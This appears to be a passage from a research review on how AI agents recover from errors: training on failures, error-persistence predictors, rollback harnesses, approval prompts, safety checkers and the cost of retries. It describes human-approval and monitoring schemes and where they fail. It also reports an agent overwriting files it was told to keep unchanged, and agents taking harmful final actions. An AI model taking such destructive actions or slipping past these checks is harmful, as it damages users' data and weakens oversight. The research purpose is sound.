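Training an agent on known failures can also improve its performance on unfamiliar tasks. ReTerm raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 13.2 points. It also raised Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores by 14.6 points, and by 6.7 to 12.4 points in three other harnesses. But these are programming tasks with clear tests, and the evidence for changing environments is weaker.

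Hui and colleagues trained a small model, STT-Agent-4B, for tasks that change partway through. They took successful runs and had a language model edit out three failures they had identified: acting on stale state, mistaking the cause of a change, and skipping the final check. Training on the unedited runs raised the overall score from 10.6% to 23.1%, while training on the edited runs raised it to 25.1%. Reinforcement learning brought it to 27.2%, still below Claude Opus 4.6 at 35.4%.

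Nearly all of the two-point gain from editing came from tasks that the change had made impossible, where the model has to recognise this and tell the user. On tasks that were still possible, the score stayed at about 19.5%. But the edits halved tool calls, from 32.7 to 15.3 per task, so the agent wasted less effort. The training tasks came from the same automated process as the test tasks, so some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the kinds of change this process produces.

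Redesigned websites provide a better test because researchers can hold back a whole design from training. In the training setup that carried over to an unseen design, Ishmam and Marino had people refine a plan for each task once, using a single version of the site. The plan described what to find but not where to click. A teacher model then followed it on every version, and the smaller model learned from the teacher's thoughts, plans and notes as well as its actions.

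Training on examples from all six versions raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 20.4% to 37.7%. Training it to copy only the actions lowered success to 18.5%, so variety alone didn't help. Some combination of written plans and notes seems to let the agent use what it has learned on a page that looks different. But the full training slightly lowered success for the Qwen3-4B variant that already reasons before acting, perhaps because the teacher reasons in a different style.

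A company also can't simply add each redesign to the training as it arrives. When Ishmam and Marino trained models on the sixth version and then on the first, performance on the sixth fell.

### Deciding when to step in

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to avoid needless interruptions. As soon as an error occurs, the system predicts whether the agent will resolve it alone.

ReCoF takes as input the goal and up to five recent steps, including screenshots. Several small models, trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, each make a prediction. GLM-5.3-Flash separately estimates how hard the error is, and that estimate determines how much weight each prediction gets.

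The main measure is Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for errors that persist and errors that resolve themselves. An F1 score is high only if a system finds most cases of a given kind and raises few false alarms. The table compares ReCoF with simply asking GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Agent's model | Macro-F1, GLM alone (%) | Macro-F1, ReCoF (%) | Persistent errors that ReCoF flags (%) | ReCoF's flags that are right (%) |
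|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9 | 74.2 | 64.4 | 72.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7 | 73.0 | 58.9 | 71.1 |

About three in ten of ReCoF's flags would interrupt an agent that was going to recover anyway. For Kimi K2.5, ReCoF would also miss about four in ten of the errors that persist. The improvement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is smaller than the variation between ReCoF's runs.

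ReCoF also starts from errors that annotators already found by reading whole trajectories. A live monitor would first have to notice the error, which is often the hardest part. Duan and colleagues carried out no interventions, so the scores don't show whether ReCoF would help agents finish more tasks.

That depends on more than the prediction. Suppose an error will persist with probability $p$, help would fix a persistent error with probability $g$, leaving it would cost $L$ minutes, and stepping in takes $c$ minutes. Stepping in is worthwhile when

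$$p\,g\,L > c.$$

If $p$ is 0.8, $L$ is 60 and $c$ is 5, help must succeed at least 10% of the time. ReCoF estimates only $p$. The chance that help succeeds, $g$, can be low. In Dokme and colleagues' tests, most models rarely recovered fully even with a repair plan.

### Letting the harness turn back

Agents are poor at restoring earlier states with a mouse and keyboard, but a harness can restore a state exactly if it has saved it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves both the agent's context and its working files before every decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses a point to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note.

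The researchers tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. With the same feedback, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it continued from its current work and 87.8% when it used AgentRewind.

In one assignment that shows how this can help, GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an image library and then catalogue files, including six deliberately broken ones that had to stay unchanged. In each approach the researchers followed in detail, the outcome depended on what happened to those six files and to the finished repairs.

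- When the agent worked onward, it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files. It made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals.
- When it restarted after each failure, it recovered the originals but lost its repairs. None of its 26 new attempts met every requirement.
- With AgentRewind, it made the same mistake, returned to just before the catalogue step, and changed the setting. It kept the repairs and met all ten requirements.

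Harder tasks might have favoured one method by chance, so Zhuang and colleagues also continued 50 runs in which working onward had failed, using both methods from the same state. AgentRewind rescued 30% of these runs, compared with 8% for working onward.

Restoring the context but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the agent never turned back, as expected from Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments with edited histories. Leaving out the note lowered it to 51.2%, probably because the agent had no record of why it had turned back and repeated the mistake.

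The agent also has to choose the right restore point and write a correct note. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), which tests a similar design, describes runs that failed because the agent returned to the wrong point or drew the wrong lesson.

Taking a snapshot of the state after every tool call can add little running time. In *Planarian* (2026), a system that does this added 1% to the running time of terminal tasks and less than 3% to that of software-configuration tasks, compared with 20% and 59% for conventional full snapshots.

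Restoring a snapshot also erases everything done since it was taken, including good work, and these timings don't account for that loss. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether a full snapshot could undo one change while keeping a later, valid one. The snapshot necessarily failed in all 300 cases. If a colleague has edited the same spreadsheet since the agent's mistake, the harness needs to reverse only the agent's changes.

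### Actions that a snapshot can't undo

AgentRewind restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so an agent that returns to a point before a payment may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a proposed safeguard that records irreversible effects so that the harness doesn't repeat them. The survey also notes that researchers have designed many rollback systems but have almost never measured how often these systems succeed under realistic faults.

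The harness has to intervene before such actions run. One option is a transaction, which holds back a group of changes until they pass a check, then applies all of them or none. *Cordon* (2026) tested transactions with validation and approval steps. The agents used 23.6% to 28.4% less text, mostly because the system stopped unsafe runs early. A company whose agents seldom act unsafely shouldn't expect that reduction, but would still have to run the checks.

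An agent can also ask a person to approve its actions. Many products already do this, and it often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only problems that occurred, so they can't show how many accidents approval prevented.

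*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, suggests reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. People would probably pay more attention to prompts if they saw fewer of them, but the study based its advice on participants' reports and didn't test it. The study also warns against harnesses that learn from past approvals, because someone who repeatedly approves the same request may only be tired.

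Asking the agent itself to reconsider helps somewhat. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks in which a fact about a person made the final action harmful, and asked them just before that action whether to stop. When the fact was on the current page, they answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks, and the share of harmful actions fell by 17 to 27 percentage points. When they had read the fact several screens earlier, they answered "stop" in only 2% to 14%. A harness could show such facts again before asking, if it could identify the relevant ones.

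Having a second model check every action is not a simple substitute for self-correction. Zhuang and colleagues tested one that rejected actions it classified as unsafe. GPT-5.4 completed far fewer assignments with this check than without it, while GPT-5.4 mini completed about the same number either way.

### Tests that the agent didn't write

AgentRewind relied on a program that alerted the agent when it had failed. Without that program, an agent would have to depend on its own checks.

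One reason to have someone else test an agent's solution is that independent checks add more evidence. At the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured, passing the agent's own check raises the chance that a solution is right from 30% to 50%. Passing a second, equally good check that made its mistakes independently would raise the chance to 70%. A second test by the same agent would add much less, because its mistakes wouldn't be independent of the first test's.

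Zhuang and colleagues did not test that argument directly. They gave every method the same outside feedback, so their results don't show how much of the success came from that feedback. The closest direct evidence is the mechanical-design study described earlier, in which agents made far fewer false claims once the harness required them to see independent measurements first.

Outside tests can also be wrong. If a test rejects a correct solution, an agent that must pass the test may break working code, and better repair skills won't prevent that. Zhuang and colleagues reduced this risk by running a reference solution for each of the 82 assignments and confirming that it met every requirement. A company could do the same for routine jobs whose correct result it already knows, but not for a job nobody has done before.

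### What checking and retrying cost

A remedy's cost is most fairly measured per completed task. If an attempt costs \$1 and succeeds half the time, each success costs \$2. If checks raise the cost per attempt to \$1.50 and the success rate to 80%, each success costs about \$1.88, so the checks save money even before counting the damage from failures. If the success rate rises only to 60%, each success costs \$2.50.

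*Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compares retries, rollbacks and restarts by the energy, rather than the money, used per successful goal. It covers only temporary faults in tasks that the model could otherwise complete reliably. For harder failures, it is less clear whether backtracking is worth the resources it uses. Zhuang and colleagues show what backtracking can achieve, but they don't answer this question because they set no limit on time, steps or text, and stopped a run only after it had failed the same requirement five times in a row.

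Training can make self-correction cheaper to run. On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, Luo and colleagues' trained agents wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text as the untrained ones but took 12% to 36% fewer turns. An agent rereads its history at every turn, so taking fewer turns lowered the total cost by 0.3% to 22.4% despite the extra text.

Allowing more attempts brings diminishing returns. Hui and colleagues gave three models up to eight attempts at each changing task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gains levelled off, and even the best model solved fewer than half of the tasks. A user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.
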